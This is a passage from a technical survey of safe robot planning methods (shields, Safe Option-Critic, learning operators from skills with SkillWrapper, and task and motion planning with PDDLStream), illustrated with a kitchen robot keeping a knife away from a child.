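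None of these methods gives guarantee 3, which concerns every state of every plan. They can work without a written model of the environment, because the robot can estimate costs from trials, but they need a cost function that assigns a cost to the harm when it happens.

### Penalizing unpredictable outcomes

*Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) changes what option-critic maximizes by subtracting a penalty for unpredictability from the expected reward. The penalty is the average squared error in the program's predictions of value, weighted by *ψ*.

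They tested it in a four-room grid with a patch of slippery cells. Entering an ordinary cell earned 0, while entering a slippery cell gave a random reward between −15 and 15. Both rewards averaged 0, so ordinary option-critic did not learn to avoid the slippery cells. Its policy took the shortest route across them, while the policy learned with *ψ* = 0.05 went around them.

The penalty weight *ψ* needs careful tuning. In the video game Q\*bert, the average score was 16,881 without the penalty, 17,642 with *ψ* = 0.05, and only 298 with *ψ* = 0.25. Jain and colleagues also kept the assumption that every option can start in every state and suggested limiting the initiation sets as future work.

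This method needs no model of the environment, but it gives no hard guarantee. It uses unpredictability as a proxy for danger, so an unexpectedly large reward adds to the penalty just as an unexpected loss does. A harm that happens every time is predictable and adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the ordinary reward has to reflect that harm.

### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a program called a shield between the learner and the robot. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule written in temporal logic. Building a shield requires this rule and a finite model of how the environment can behave, called an abstraction. The abstraction needs no rewards or probabilities, but it must allow every behavior that can occur in the real environment.

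Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 liter flows out per second. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in, and every change of the valve must last at least three seconds. The method works as follows:

1. It combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. In each turn, the environment chooses the next observation and the controller chooses an action. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
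2. It finds the winning region, the states from which the controller can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
3. While the system runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to stay in the winning region.

The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 liters, so a tank at 94 liters might reach 100. A check covering only the next second would detect the danger too late.

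Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the learner cannot break the rule during or after training, as long as the abstraction is correct. This provides guarantee 3 even when nobody can read the policy. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. One version of the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions. The other replaces unsafe choices after the learner makes them, and must stay in place after training because the learner may not have learned to avoid those choices.

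In the kitchen, the environment controls the child's movements, so the controller cannot assume she will walk away, though a classical planner might. If she can walk to the table at any time, a state with the knife on the table is outside the winning region even while she is in another room. The shield would therefore block PlaceOn(knife, table) even when the kitchen is empty, but still allow the robot to put the knife in the drawer. If the shield checks primitive actions as well as the choice of option, it also applies while the arm is moving.

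The guarantee depends on a correct abstraction and on sensors that report its facts correctly. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won and the shield no longer has to enforce the rule. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, criticize classical shields for relying on fixed specifications and hand-crafted abstractions. Their shield detects broken assumptions while the system runs and repairs its specification, weakening the system's goals only when necessary. But it can begin the repair only after an assumption has failed, for example when a child who was assumed to stay in the next room is already at the table.

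## Learning preconditions and effects from a robot's own skills

An engineer who writes operators by hand usually chooses the predicates first, by intuition, and then works out how the robot can sense them. These predicates may miss distinctions that matter to the robot's skills. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) instead starts with a set of options and derives the predicates that a planner needs to combine them. Its method turns the options' initiation sets and outcomes into the preconditions and effects of classical planning.

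### Symbols as sets of states

In this account, a symbol names both a test the robot can run on its sensor data and the set of states that pass it. For example, "at the table" names all the states in which the robot counts as being at the table.

Suppose the robot starts somewhere in a set of states *Z₀* and plans to run options *o₁, o₂, …, oₙ*. Let *I(o)* be the initiation set of option *o*. The image *Im(Z, o)* is the set of states in which *o* might end if it starts in *Z*.

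1. The robot is certain to be able to start *o₁* if and only if *Z₀* ⊆ *I(o₁)*, because then every possible starting state allows it.
2. After *o₁*, the robot is somewhere in *Z₁* = *Im(Z₀, o₁)*. It is certain to be able to start *o₂* if and only if *Z₁* ⊆ *I(o₂)*.
3. The same test applies to every later option, with *Zᵢ* = *Im(Zᵢ₋₁, oᵢ)*.

Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as a last option that can start only in goal states. A plan is then certain to reach the goal if every state it could end in is a goal state.

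A planner can therefore check any plan for guarantees 1 and 2 if it has a symbol for each initiation set and can calculate images. These symbols are also necessary, because the test is "if and only if", so any other correct test must draw the same distinctions. The test rejects even plans that rarely fail. If Open(drawer) leaves the drawer half shut once in a thousand runs, and PlaceIn needs it fully open, then the image of Open is not inside the initiation set of PlaceIn and the drawer plan fails the test.

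### Two kinds of skill with short descriptions

Images can be arbitrarily complicated. If an option led from each starting state to a different, unrelated end state, only a full list could describe its image. Konidaris and colleagues identify two common kinds of skill that avoid this problem.

A **subgoal option**, such as driving to the charger, ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. The planner needs only two symbols for it, one for its initiation set and one for the set of states it ends in, called its effect set. The planner can draw an arrow from one option to another whenever the effect set of the first lies inside the initiation set of the second. Any path along these arrows is a plan that is guaranteed to run if its first option can start. "Go through the door you are facing" is not a subgoal option, because where the robot ends up depends on the door, but an engineer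 can split it into one subgoal option per door.

An **abstract subgoal option** moves some state variables to a subgoal and leaves the rest alone. PlaceIn(knife, drawer) changes the positions of the arm and the knife but not those of the plates. Given a set of starting states, the option's image contains the states that match the effect set in the variables it changes and the starting set in all the others. The frame assumption is here a property of the skill, which an engineer can test by running it. Konidaris and colleagues give an algorithm that converts such options into PDDL operators and prove that the operators correctly predict which plans can run. In the worst case, the PDDL description is exponentially larger than the number of options.

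They tested the conversion in a simulated playroom with 20 options and a state of 33 continuous variables. The hardest goal is to make a toy monkey cry out, which happens if a bell rings in the dark while music is playing. The music button works only with the light on, so the agent must turn on the light, start the music, turn off the light and throw a ball at the bell. The algorithm produced 20 symbols in about half a second. An ordinary planner then took under 3 milliseconds to find a 13-step plan that is certain to work from any starting arrangement of the objects.

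For that test, Konidaris and colleagues had written the initiation and effect sets by hand. When they had a program learn the sets from thousands of examples, the learned sets were unsuitable for planning. Moving the hand to a button brings it within 0.05 units, and pressing the button requires it to be within 0.05 units, so the effect set of moving only just fits inside the initiation set of pressing. Many of the learned thresholds were nearer 0.045. A hand that stops at 0.048 would then be classified as too far away, and the planner would reject a plan that always works.

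### Success probabilities

To address this, they replaced sets with probability distributions. The probability that a plan runs to the end is *p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*, where *pⱼ* is the probability that option *j* can start, given that all the earlier ones have run.

Suppose the kitchen robot is holding the knife and plans to run MoveTo(table), Open(drawer) and PlaceIn(knife, drawer). MoveTo can always start, but it does not always stop in the same place. Open works unless the robot is too far away, and PlaceIn works only from close up. After PlaceIn, the knife is in the drawer 95 percent of the time.

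| Step | Robot's position beforehand | Probability that the step can run |
|---|---|---|
| MoveTo(table) | elsewhere in the kitchen | 1 |
| Open(drawer) | close 70%, at arm's length 20%, too far 10% | 0.90 |
| PlaceIn(knife, drawer) | close 78%, at arm's length 22% | 0.78 |
| Goal | close 100% | 0.95 |

The plan succeeds with probability 1 × 0.90 × 0.78 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67. The percentages change in the third row because the robot cannot have been too far away if Open ran. Using the original 70 percent instead of 78 would count the failures from being too far away twice and give 0.60.

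A learned probability can also reflect the robot's uncertainty about a state it has not tried. A state is either in an option's initiation set or not, so if the robot estimates a 90 percent chance that it can start the option there, the other 10 percent reflects that uncertainty. More trials would reduce the uncertainty, but they would not make a slippery gripper more reliable.

Rounding a high probability up to certainty can also hide risk. In a computer game about finding treasure, an agent ran 4,000 options, built 345 rules from the results and found a 42-step plan in less than a fifth of a second. The program treated a rule as certain to be executable if it estimated the chance at more than 95 percent. If each step could run 96 percent of the time, the whole plan would run to the end only 18 percent of the time.

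### A bottle, a cooler and a cupboard

Konidaris and colleagues then tried the method on Anathema Device, a two-armed mobile robot that had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The robot could not open either one while holding the bottle. The open cupboard door blocked a light switch, and when the lamp inside the cupboard was on, it was too bright for the robot to see the bottle. The experimenters supplied the skills but no predicates.

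The robot learned 12 operators from 167 skill executions, using depth images, its position and its joint angles. With these operators, a planner took 5 milliseconds to find a plan for moving the bottle to the cupboard. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside, drove to the cupboard, turned off the lamp, opened the door and then went back for the bottle.

Some of the learned operators were wrong. One gives a 4 percent chance that driving to the cupboard flips the light switch, because image compression distorted one recorded example. By contrast, the operator for opening the cooler correctly gives a 7.7 percent chance of failure, since the lid bounced shut in one of 13 attempts. A planner that has only these probabilities cannot distinguish the false effect from the real failure.

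The operator for taking the bottle out of the cupboard requires the gripper to be empty and the bottle not to be in the cooler, but it does not require the bottle to be in the cupboard. These conditions were enough during training because the bottle was always in the gripper, the cooler or the cupboard. If someone carried the bottle out of the room, the planner would still predict that the robot could take it out of the cupboard.

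### Inventing predicates from a success and a failure

The symbols that Anathema learned had names like symbol4, and people had to look at averaged images to work out what they meant. Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, use a foundation model, a large neural network trained on text and images, to produce predicates that people can read. They released the system in November 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. SkillWrapper starts with a robot's skills and no predicates or operators, and repeats three steps:

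1. **Collect data.** The foundation model suggests sequences of skills. SkillWrapper favors sequences that should produce a chosen mix of successes and failures and that put skills together in new pairs. The robot runs one sequence and records images before and after each skill, along with whether the skill succeeded.
2. **Invent predicates.** SkillWrapper looks for a success and a failure of the same skill that its current operators cannot tell apart. The foundation model sees both cases and proposes a predicate that distinguishes them, then judges from the images whether it is true in each recorded state. SkillWrapper keeps the predicate if the resulting operators account for enough of the recorded runs.
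3. **Learn operators.** SkillWrapper groups a skill's successful runs by what changed. Each group becomes one operator, whose preconditions are the facts that were true at the start of every run in the group.

Suppose PlaceIn(knife, drawer) has succeeded once and failed once, and the robot was holding the knife both times. If "holding" is the only predicate so far, the operator predicts success in both cases. From the two pictures, the foundation model could propose a new predicate, "the drawer is open".

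SkillWrapper also invents a predicate when a successful and a failed attempt at a skill appear to have caused the same change. It needed this second rule for spreading peanut butter on bread. No later skill depended on the bread being covered, so no failed precondition would have revealed the missing predicate.

### What the theorems require

Yang and colleagues call a model correct if, for every skill, it predicts exactly which states the skill succeeds from and which states count as success afterwards. They prove that any correct model learned by SkillWrapper is sound and complete. The proof assumes that skills are deterministic and that the robot can observe the whole state and tell whether each attempt succeeded. It does not cover plans that reach a state where two operators for the same skill apply but predict different effects.

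Two more theorems concern how close the learned model comes to being correct:

- Once SkillWrapper has resolved every confusing pair, its model agrees with the recorded success or failure of every skill execution. This holds even if the foundation model misjudges some images, because it concerns only the recorded data.
- As the robot collects more episodes, the model's average error tends to zero. This requires the foundation model's judgments to be correct. It also requires the learned model to come from a fixed, finite collection *H* and to fit all the data.

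According to one version of the second theorem, the probability that the average error exceeds *ε* after *K* episodes is at most |*H*|e^(−*Kε*). This bound is too loose to be useful. For five skills, five objects and six predicates that each relate up to two objects, Yang and colleagues' formula for the size of *H* implies that guaranteeing an average error below 10 percent would take more than 10⁷⁵ episodes. Far fewer may be enough, but the theorem does not prove it. The average also covers only situations like those in the trials, so a mistake about something rare hardly affects it.

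A model that agrees with past data can still be unsafe. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) gives the example of a model whose effects are all correct but whose actions have no preconditions. Such a model agrees with any record in which every action succeeded, but it would allow a plan in which the robot puts a knife into a closed drawer. SkillWrapper relies on recorded failures to rule out such models.

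Another approach is to be pessimistic and treat every fact that was true in all successful runs as a possible precondition. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) showed how to use this approach to produce plans that are guaranteed to work, learning from successful runs alone. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* also learns an optimistic model, so a robot could plan with the pessimistic model and use the optimistic one to report that no plan exists. The two models require a suitable set of predicates and correct observations of whether they are true. SkillWrapper relies on the foundation model for both the predicates and the observations.

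### Results in simulation and on robots

Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper with GPT-5 in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where a robot makes burgers. They used 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones and 10 impossible ones, for which the right answer is that no plan exists. The table shows the percentage of problems each method got right, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
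|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81 | 58 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |
| Operators learned with the simulator's own predicates | 79 | 22 | 42 |
| ViLa, a foundation model that chooses each action directly | 46 | 14 | 20 |
| SkillWrapper with randomly chosen trials | 4 | 0 | 100 |

The simulator's eight predicates describe every state without ambiguity, but none of them expresses that an object has nothing on top of it, so the planner tried to pull objects from the bottom of a stack. SkillWrapper invented a predicate for this missing condition.

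The version with random trials scored 100 percent on impossible problems because it had learned too few operators to plan much at all. SkillWrapper's perfect score is better evidence, since the system also solved most of the easy problems. But it failed on 60 percent of the hard problems, all of which had solutions, so its failure to solve a problem doesn't prove that the problem is impossible.

On a real Franka robot arm, SkillWrapper learned operators in three small settings and then used them in a larger one. It solved about three quarters of the problems from the small settings, compared with two thirds for the expert's operators. The planner recognized only 67 percent of the impossible problems with SkillWrapper's operators and 47 percent with the expert's. For the rest, it returned a plan for something the robot could not do, which would never happen with a sound model and correctly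 read images. These figures come from three runs with five problems of each kind, so the differences between methods are uncertain.

### Misread images

The likely cause is errors in the planner's starting state, which limit how accurate its plans can be. Yang and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgments by hand and found that 86.7 percent were correct for the Franka arm. Its judgments of two predicates, "gripper empty" and "holding", were correct only 60 percent of the time, probably because a sponge was close in color to the background. Errors in those two predicates caused all the planning failures they examined on that robot.

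On a second robot, with two Kuka arms, the model had 12 predicates and the accuracy was 98.5 percent. If errors were independent, about one image in six would still give at least one wrong fact (1 − 0.985¹² ≈ 0.17). When the experimenters gave the Franka arm new objects, accuracy in judging whether something was stacked on a plate fell to 73 percent, and GPT-5 could mistake a small plate for a saucer.

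Some facts are not visible in an image. *PDDL-ART* (2026) includes an oil change in which the engine cap is fastened both at the start and at the end. A goal that mentions only the fastened cap is true before the robot acts, so the system needs a predicate such as "opened once", which depends on memory. SkillWrapper excludes such cases because it assumes that the robot can observe the whole state.

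A robot can also use learned predicates to check its progress. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), each skill predicts both how the robot should move and which predicates will be true. The robot uses these predicate predictions to check whether a skill had its intended effect, and replans if it did not. This helps with guarantee 5, but has much the same limits as PLANEX.

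### Learning requires failures

SkillWrapper invents a predicate only after a skill has both succeeded and failed. In random trials, the simulated robot hardly ever cooked anything, because cooking requires the food to be on the stove and the gripper to be empty, so there were almost no successes to compare with the failures. For skills that usually work, failures are scarce instead. If PlaceOn(knife, table) fails only when the table is wet, and the table was dry in every trial, the learned operator will not include a dry table as a precondition.

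Inventing too many predicates causes a different problem. In one comparison, a single extra predicate, "on the cutting board", split the simulated robot's successful runs into groups too small for the learning algorithm to remove irrelevant facts from the preconditions. The planner then missed real solutions because the operators required conditions that the skills did not need.

Failures can also be harmful. Yang and colleagues gave the Kuka robot a task with dead ends, from which it could not recover by itself. SkillWrapper still outperformed the other methods within five rounds of learning, but a household robot should not learn to handle dangerous objects, such as knives, by dropping them. *TANDEM* (2026) avoids some trials by using a vision-language model to write the operators as well as the predicates. When the robot lacks a skill, such as lifting open a box, the new operator assigns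 that step to a person, who performs it by remote control. The system then checks from an image whether the box is open. Until someone performs the step, though, its preconditions and effects are untested predictions from the vision-language model.

### Harm that does not make a skill fail

PlaceOn(knife, table) works just as well when a child is standing at the table. Her presence therefore does not normally distinguish successes from failures, so SkillWrapper would not normally invent child-near(table). Supplying the predicate by hand would not be enough. If no child was present during the trials, the predicate is false in every recorded state, and SkillWrapper discards predicates that never change. If a child was present in some successful trials, her absence does not become a precondition because it was not common to all the successes.

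The same gap follows from Konidaris and colleagues' theorem. Their symbols are necessary and sufficient for deciding whether a plan can run, and a child's presence does not affect whether it can. The symbols record what matters to the robot's skills, so, as Konidaris and colleagues point out, a robot that drives to the middle of each wall needs different symbols from one that follows the walls to the corners, even in the same room.

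An engineer could add a forbidden set *F*, containing the states in which a knife lies near a child, and require every *Zᵢ* in the plan to stay outside it. The images would then have to be accurate with respect to *F*, but Konidaris and colleagues allow an approximate image as long as it never changes whether another option is judged able to start. Such an image can still be wrong about how close the knife is to the child. Images also leave out the knife's path through the air, as STRIPS states do.

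A program can learn the missing effect from data if it has the right predicates. The algorithm in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) could learn that the knife comes within reach if a child is near the table. Every plan made with the learned model will run and produce the predicted states, but learning is tractable only when each effect has a limited number of conditions. Someone must still think of within-reach as a predicate and record trials in which it changes, perhaps using a doll instead of a child.

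Research on negative side effects, meaning unintended harm from a robot doing its assigned task, describes the same difficulty. In an example from *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), a robot's model contains everything it needs to push a box efficiently, but not what happens when the box crosses a rug, so the robot dirties the rug. A common remedy is to learn a penalty from human feedback, but this usually assumes that the robot's state already includes the relevant features, such as where the rug is. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a method that puts the assigned task first and accepts only a set loss in task performance to reduce side effects. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules put avoiding harm first. That order is safer in the case of a knife and a child, but it requires a predicate for the harm.

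## Task and motion planning: adding geometry to operators

Suppose the knife is on the counter behind a large jug, and the kitchen robot has to put the knife in the open drawer. The operator for PickUp(knife) requires the robot to be at the counter with an empty gripper. Both conditions hold, so a symbolic planner can begin with PickUp(knife), and a plan validator will accept the plan. But the robot cannot carry out the plan without first moving the jug, because its arm would hit the jug on every route to the knife.

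An engineer could add the precondition that nothing is in the way, but the planner would need to know when that is true. *FFRob* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2016) explains that which objects the robot must move depends on their shapes, the robot's shape, where its base stands and which path it follows. Moving any object can change which others are in the way, so fixed add and delete lists cannot keep track of them. Shakey's operators could leave out geometry because every legal symbolic plan was effectively executable in its rooms.

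Task and motion planning (TAMP) chooses a sequence of actions together with the grasps, positions and paths needed to carry them out. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, opens with the example of a robot that has to pour the contents of a cup into a bowl, but a block obstructs the grasps it could reach. The planner adds steps to move the block, although the goal does not include moving it.

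### Operators with continuous parameters

In TAMP, an operator's parameters include geometric quantities as well as named objects. The two operators below follow Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2018), whose *PDDLStream* extends PDDL to such problems:

```
(:action Pick
  :parameters (?o ?p ?g ?q)
  :precondition (and (Kin ?o ?p ?g ?q) (AtPose ?o ?p)
                     (Empty) (AtConf ?q))
  :effect (and (Holding ?o ?g)
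               (not (AtPose ?o ?p)) (not (Empty))))

(:action Move
  :parameters (?q1 ?t ?q2)
  :precondition (and (Motion ?q1 ?t ?q2) (AtConf ?q1)
                     (forall (?o) (imply (Object ?o) (Safe ?t ?o))))
  :effect (and (AtConf ?q2) (not (AtConf ?q1))))
```

- The pose *p* is the object's position and orientation, which takes six numbers.
- The grasp *g* is the object's position and orientation relative to the gripper.
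- The configuration *q* fixes the robot's base and joints, which takes 11 numbers for the PR2 robot in their experiments.
- The path *t* is a list of configurations leading from *q1* to *q2*. It belongs to Move because the arm reaches the knife before the gripper closes.

Kin relates the first three. It is true if configuration *q* puts the gripper where it must be to hold the object at pose *p* with grasp *g*. For a robot that slides along a rail, *Sampling-Based Methods for Factored Task and Motion Planning* (2018) writes this as *q* + *g* = *p*. If the knife is at 10 and the gripper holds objects 1 unit ahead of the robot, the robot must be at 9.

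Motion requires the path to join the two configurations, respect the joint limits, and avoid the robot's own body and the fixed furniture. Safe requires the path to miss each movable object where it now stands. The planner uses the jug's current pose to work out whether the way to the knife is clear, so no operator has to list this as an effect, and moving the jug may make an unsafe path safe.

Because the path is a parameter, a rule can also cover the knife's motion, which a STRIPS state leaves out. An engineer could require every configuration on the path to keep the knife at least half a meter from the child. Garrett and colleagues used a similar constraint when a PR2 made coffee, limiting how far the gripper could tilt while holding a full cup or spoon to avoid spills.

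### Finding the actions and the numbers

A plan skeleton is a sequence of actions with the numbers left open, such as Move, Pick(knife), Move, Place(knife). To fill it in, a planner must find numbers that satisfy all the constraints at once. Some planners use numerical optimization, which adjusts all the numbers together but may get stuck at values that still violate a constraint. Others use samplers, which generate values for one or a few constraints at a time.

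On the rail, a sampler takes *p* and *g* as given and calculates *q* = *p* − *g*, because values of *q*, *g* and *p* chosen independently at random have zero probability of satisfying *q* + *g* = *p* exactly. For a real arm, the corresponding calculation is called inverse kinematics.

*Integrated Task and Motion Planning* sorts planners by the order in which they make these choices:

- **Actions first.** The planner finds a complete skeleton and then looks for numbers. If it finds none, it tries another skeleton. This suits many everyday problems, because finding a skeleton is usually cheap compared with finding the numbers.
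- **Numbers first.** The planner samples grasps, placements and configurations, records which ones fit together, and passes the resulting finite problem to an ordinary planner. If there is no plan, it samples more. This works well when sampling is cheap, but many of the samples turn out to be irrelevant.
- **Interleaved.** The planner adds an action, looks for its numbers, and then adds the next. It can abandon a skeleton early if the first few steps already conflict. Since each action may have infinitely many possible values, it must keep returning to earlier choices to try new ones.

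Planners can also reuse failures. If the knife is on a shelf beyond the robot's reach, every skeleton that picks it up from there will fail. A planner that traces the failure to this Kin constraint can discard all those skeletons together.

### PDDLStream and the knife behind the jug

PDDLStream connects an ordinary PDDL planner to samplers called streams. The planner needs a description of what each stream takes, what it returns and which fact then holds, but not of how the stream works inside.

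| Stream | Takes | Returns | Fact it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| grasps | object | grasp | the grasp suits the object |
| poses | object, surface | pose | the object rests stably on the surface |
| ik | object, pose, grasp | configuration | Kin |
| motion | two configurations | path | Motion |
| cfree | path, object, pose | yes or no | the path misses the object at that pose |

Motion planning and collision checking are slow, so the best of the four algorithms that Garrett and colleagues compare, called Adaptive, finds a plausible plan before it calls any streams. On the knife problem, it would go roughly as follows:

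1. **Create placeholders.** The algorithm assumes that every stream will succeed and makes up a name for each result, such as "grasp A of the knife" or "path A". Streams can feed one another without end, so it limits the length of the chain. A grasp has level 1, a configuration that uses it level 2, a path to that configuration level 3, and a collision check on the path level 4.
2. **Search.** Fast Downward treats the placeholders as ordinary objects. At level 4 it finds a plan that moves to the knife, picks it up, moves to the drawer and places it there.
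3. **Work backward.** From the plan's preconditions, the algorithm lists the stream calls that would have to succeed, including a check that path A misses the jug.
4. **Call the streams.** The grasps stream returns a real grasp, ik a configuration, and motion a path that avoids the counter. Then cfree fails, because the gripper overlaps the jug at the end of the path.
5. **Search again.** Calling a stream raises its level, so the failed check is no longer available under the current limit. Fast Downward finds a longer plan that first moves the jug to "pose B". The new path to the knife has to miss the jug only at pose B, and no check has ruled that out.
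6. **Fill in the new plan.** The streams supply a grasp for the jug, a place to put it, and the paths. If the jug is still in the way at its new pose, the algorithm samples another. It returns the plan once every placeholder has a real value.

If the first plan fails a check, it might still work with another grasp. Adaptive therefore keeps old plans in a queue and divides its time equally between searching for new plans and trying new values in old ones.

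Garrett and colleagues tested this situation with a red block in front of a blue one that the robot could grasp only from the side. The first plan could never work, but there were many ways to carry out the plan that moved the red block. A second blue block stood in the open but farther away, so the plan with less driving had more actions. Their numbers-first algorithm solved only 83 percent of these problems within the two-minute limit.

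### What the planner guarantees

In PDDLStream, a plan is a solution if every fact that it requires, but that its own actions don't produce, is either true at the start or certified by a stream. PLANEX collected these same facts in its first kernel. A returned plan therefore has guarantees 1 and 2 in a model that includes geometry: the robot can reach every grasp, the paths connect, and no path collides with anything in the model.

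The guarantee depends on the streams being correct. The collision checker tests only the configurations listed in a path, so it could miss a thin object between two configurations that are too far apart. An ordinary plan validator would not detect this error, because it does not recheck the certified facts. Guarantee 6 therefore requires recomputing the geometry, preferably with a different collision checker.

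Guarantee 4 is much weaker than in classical planning. Garrett and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every PDDLStream problem, whether a plan exists. Their proof uses a stream that simulates one step of a computer program each time the planner calls it, and certifies the goal if the program halts. A plan exists exactly when the program halts, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether every program halts. Standard TAMP problems are decidable with exact geometric methods, but most practical planners use sampling or optimization.

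What sampling planners usually offer is probabilistic completeness: if a solution exists, the probability that the planner has not yet found one approaches zero as its running time grows. *Sampling-Based Methods for Factored Task and Motion Planning* proves this for two algorithms under the following conditions:

- The problem is robustly feasible, which means that some skeleton has a solution that still works after any sufficiently small change to the numbers the samplers choose.
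- The samplers are dense, which means that they come arbitrarily close to every value their constraints allow.
- The symbolic search is sound and complete, and the algorithm returns to every relevant sampler again and again.

If the drawer is exactly as long as the knife, only one placement fits, and random sampling has zero probability of finding it. With a few millimeters to spare, the problem is robustly feasible, but the theorem does not bound how long the search will take. If 1 in 100 sampled placements works, the chance that 1,000 independent samples all fail is about 0.004 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If only 1 in 10,000 works, that chance is about 90 percent, so a failed search may be weak evidence that no plan exists.

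### Trusting a plan before its details are known

A robot could save time if it knew a symbolic plan would work before calculating the paths. Bacchus and Yang (1991) studied when this is possible in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A planning hierarchy has this property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, every abstract plan can be refined into one, so the planner never has to go back for a different abstract plan. Shakey's planner relied on the property. The kitchen with the jug lacks it, because the direct plan for fetching the knife can't be refined into a detailed solution, although a longer plan can.

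In a longer paper, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang call the property a strong requirement that is not often met in practice. They model the case where each abstract plan has only a probability *p* of being refinable. For example, if *p* is 20 percent and the plans are independent, a planner that commits to its first plan fails 80 percent of the time, while one that can try ten fails about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). In their experiments, abstraction sped up search only when most abstract plans were refinable, and otherwise sometimes slowed it. The problem persists in current systems. In tests of a planner for several robot arms, *ScheduleStream* (2025) reports that a hierarchical baseline failed several tasks because it did not backtrack.

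Bacchus and Yang also describe a guarantee in the opposite direction. If the abstract model differs from the detailed one only by leaving out preconditions, every detailed plan has an abstract counterpart, so if no abstract plan exists, no detailed plan does either. This restores guarantee 4 in some cases. If the drawer is locked and no operator unlocks it, the search fails even on the assumption that every grasp and path will work, so the planner can correctly report that no plan exists.

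Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe found a way to trust some high-level plans even where downward refinement fails in general. They describe a high-level action, such as Fetch(knife), by the set of states the robot could reach with some choice of details. They call this description angelic because the planner can choose the details that help it reach the goal. The exact set is often too complicated to calculate, so the planner uses two approximations. The inner set contains only states the robot can reach, and the outer set contains every state it can reach and perhaps others.

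- If the inner set for a plan contains a goal state, the plan has a working refinement, and the planner can commit to it.
- If the outer set contains no goal state, the planner can discard the plan.
- Otherwise, the planner has to work out more of the details.

For Fetch(knife), the inner description might guarantee success only if nothing stands within 30 centimeters of the knife. With the jug in front of the knife, this description guarantees nothing, but the outer set still includes states in which the robot holds the knife, so the planner examines the action in more detail. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (2018) applies the same idea to costs. Its algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the cost of each abstract plan and drops a plan if the lower bound is infinite.

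One reachable goal state is enough here because the planner chooses the grasp and the path. Konidaris and colleagues required every possible end state of a plan to be a goal state, since the outcome can also depend on things a planner cannot choose, such as whether the knife slips or where the child walks.

### Two arms at one table

Planners can now coordinate two arms in a shared space, where a plan can fail because the arms collide or because each waits for the other to move. *High-Performance Dual-Arm Task and Motion Planning for Tabletop Rearrangement* (2025) presents SDAR, which found a plan free of collisions and deadlocks in 100 percent of its test cases. A baseline that extends an optimal single-arm planner succeeded in 85 percent.

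Swapping parts of the two systems shows how much each layer depends on the other. Success fell to 49 percent with SDAR's task planner and a different motion planner, cuRobo, and was 11 percent with cuRobo and the baseline's task planner. These figures count plans that work in the geometric model, so they do not account for slipping objects or errors in camera-based position estimates.

### Where the geometric model fails

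*Integrated Task and Motion Planning* describes a class of problems in which, as in classical planning, the outcome of every action is certain and the planner has complete knowledge. It also assumes that every object in these problems is made of rigid parts with known shapes.

In the real-world tests of PDDLStream, a PR2 looked at the scene with a depth camera, made a plan, and carried it out without using further observations to correct it. If the camera places the jug 2 centimeters from its true position and the planned path clears the jug by 1 centimeter, the arm may hit it. An engineer could pad every object in the model by 2 centimeters, but this might close the only gap through which the robot can reach the knife. Without feedback, the plan also loses guarantee 5, since the robot would go on to the drawer even if it had dropped the knife.

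The operator also simplifies grasping by treating the knife as rigidly attached once the gripper closes, although a real knife can turn between the fingers. Matoses Gimenez, Wilde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-Entropy Optimization of Physically Grounded Task and Motion Plans* that such simplifications can produce plans that fail because they neglect dynamics and contact. They instead run candidate plans in a physics simulator, using the same controllers as the real robot. In their demonstrations, the robot could use the shape of its surroundings to move an object. The simulator can catch more kinds of failure than a collision checker, but its values for friction and weight may differ from the real knife's.

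If the child walks up after the robot has planned its path, the arm may carry the knife straight toward her, even though the path satisfied the half-meter rule when it was planned. The robot could replan, but that may take two minutes, which is too slow if the child arrives in two seconds. A faster mechanism has to stop the arm, such as a reflex like that of Brooks's robot Allen or a shield that checks each movement.

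Someone also has to write the operators and streams, and a small omission can matter. The Move operator above checks for collisions between the robot and each object on the counter, but not for collisions between those objects and the one in the robot's gripper. Garrett and colleagues mention that they left this condition out of the printed version for simplicity. A planner that used the operator as printed could produce a path that swings the knife through the jug, or through a child whom the model lists as an object, and still count the path as safe.

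## How a language model chooses the next skill

Every planner described so far needs a model of the robot's skills, and someone has to write that model or run trials so a program can learn it. In 2022, robotics researchers began to leave this model out. A language model can already list the steps for making breakfast, so they tested whether a robot could follow such a list.

### Household plans from text alone

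In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to plan tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household. They gave it one example of a task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task, and GPT-3 continued the text with a plan. Ten people judged whether the steps would complete each of 88 tasks. On average, they accepted 78 percent of GPT-3's plans, compared with 70 percent of plans written by people, who had used a more restrictive tool.

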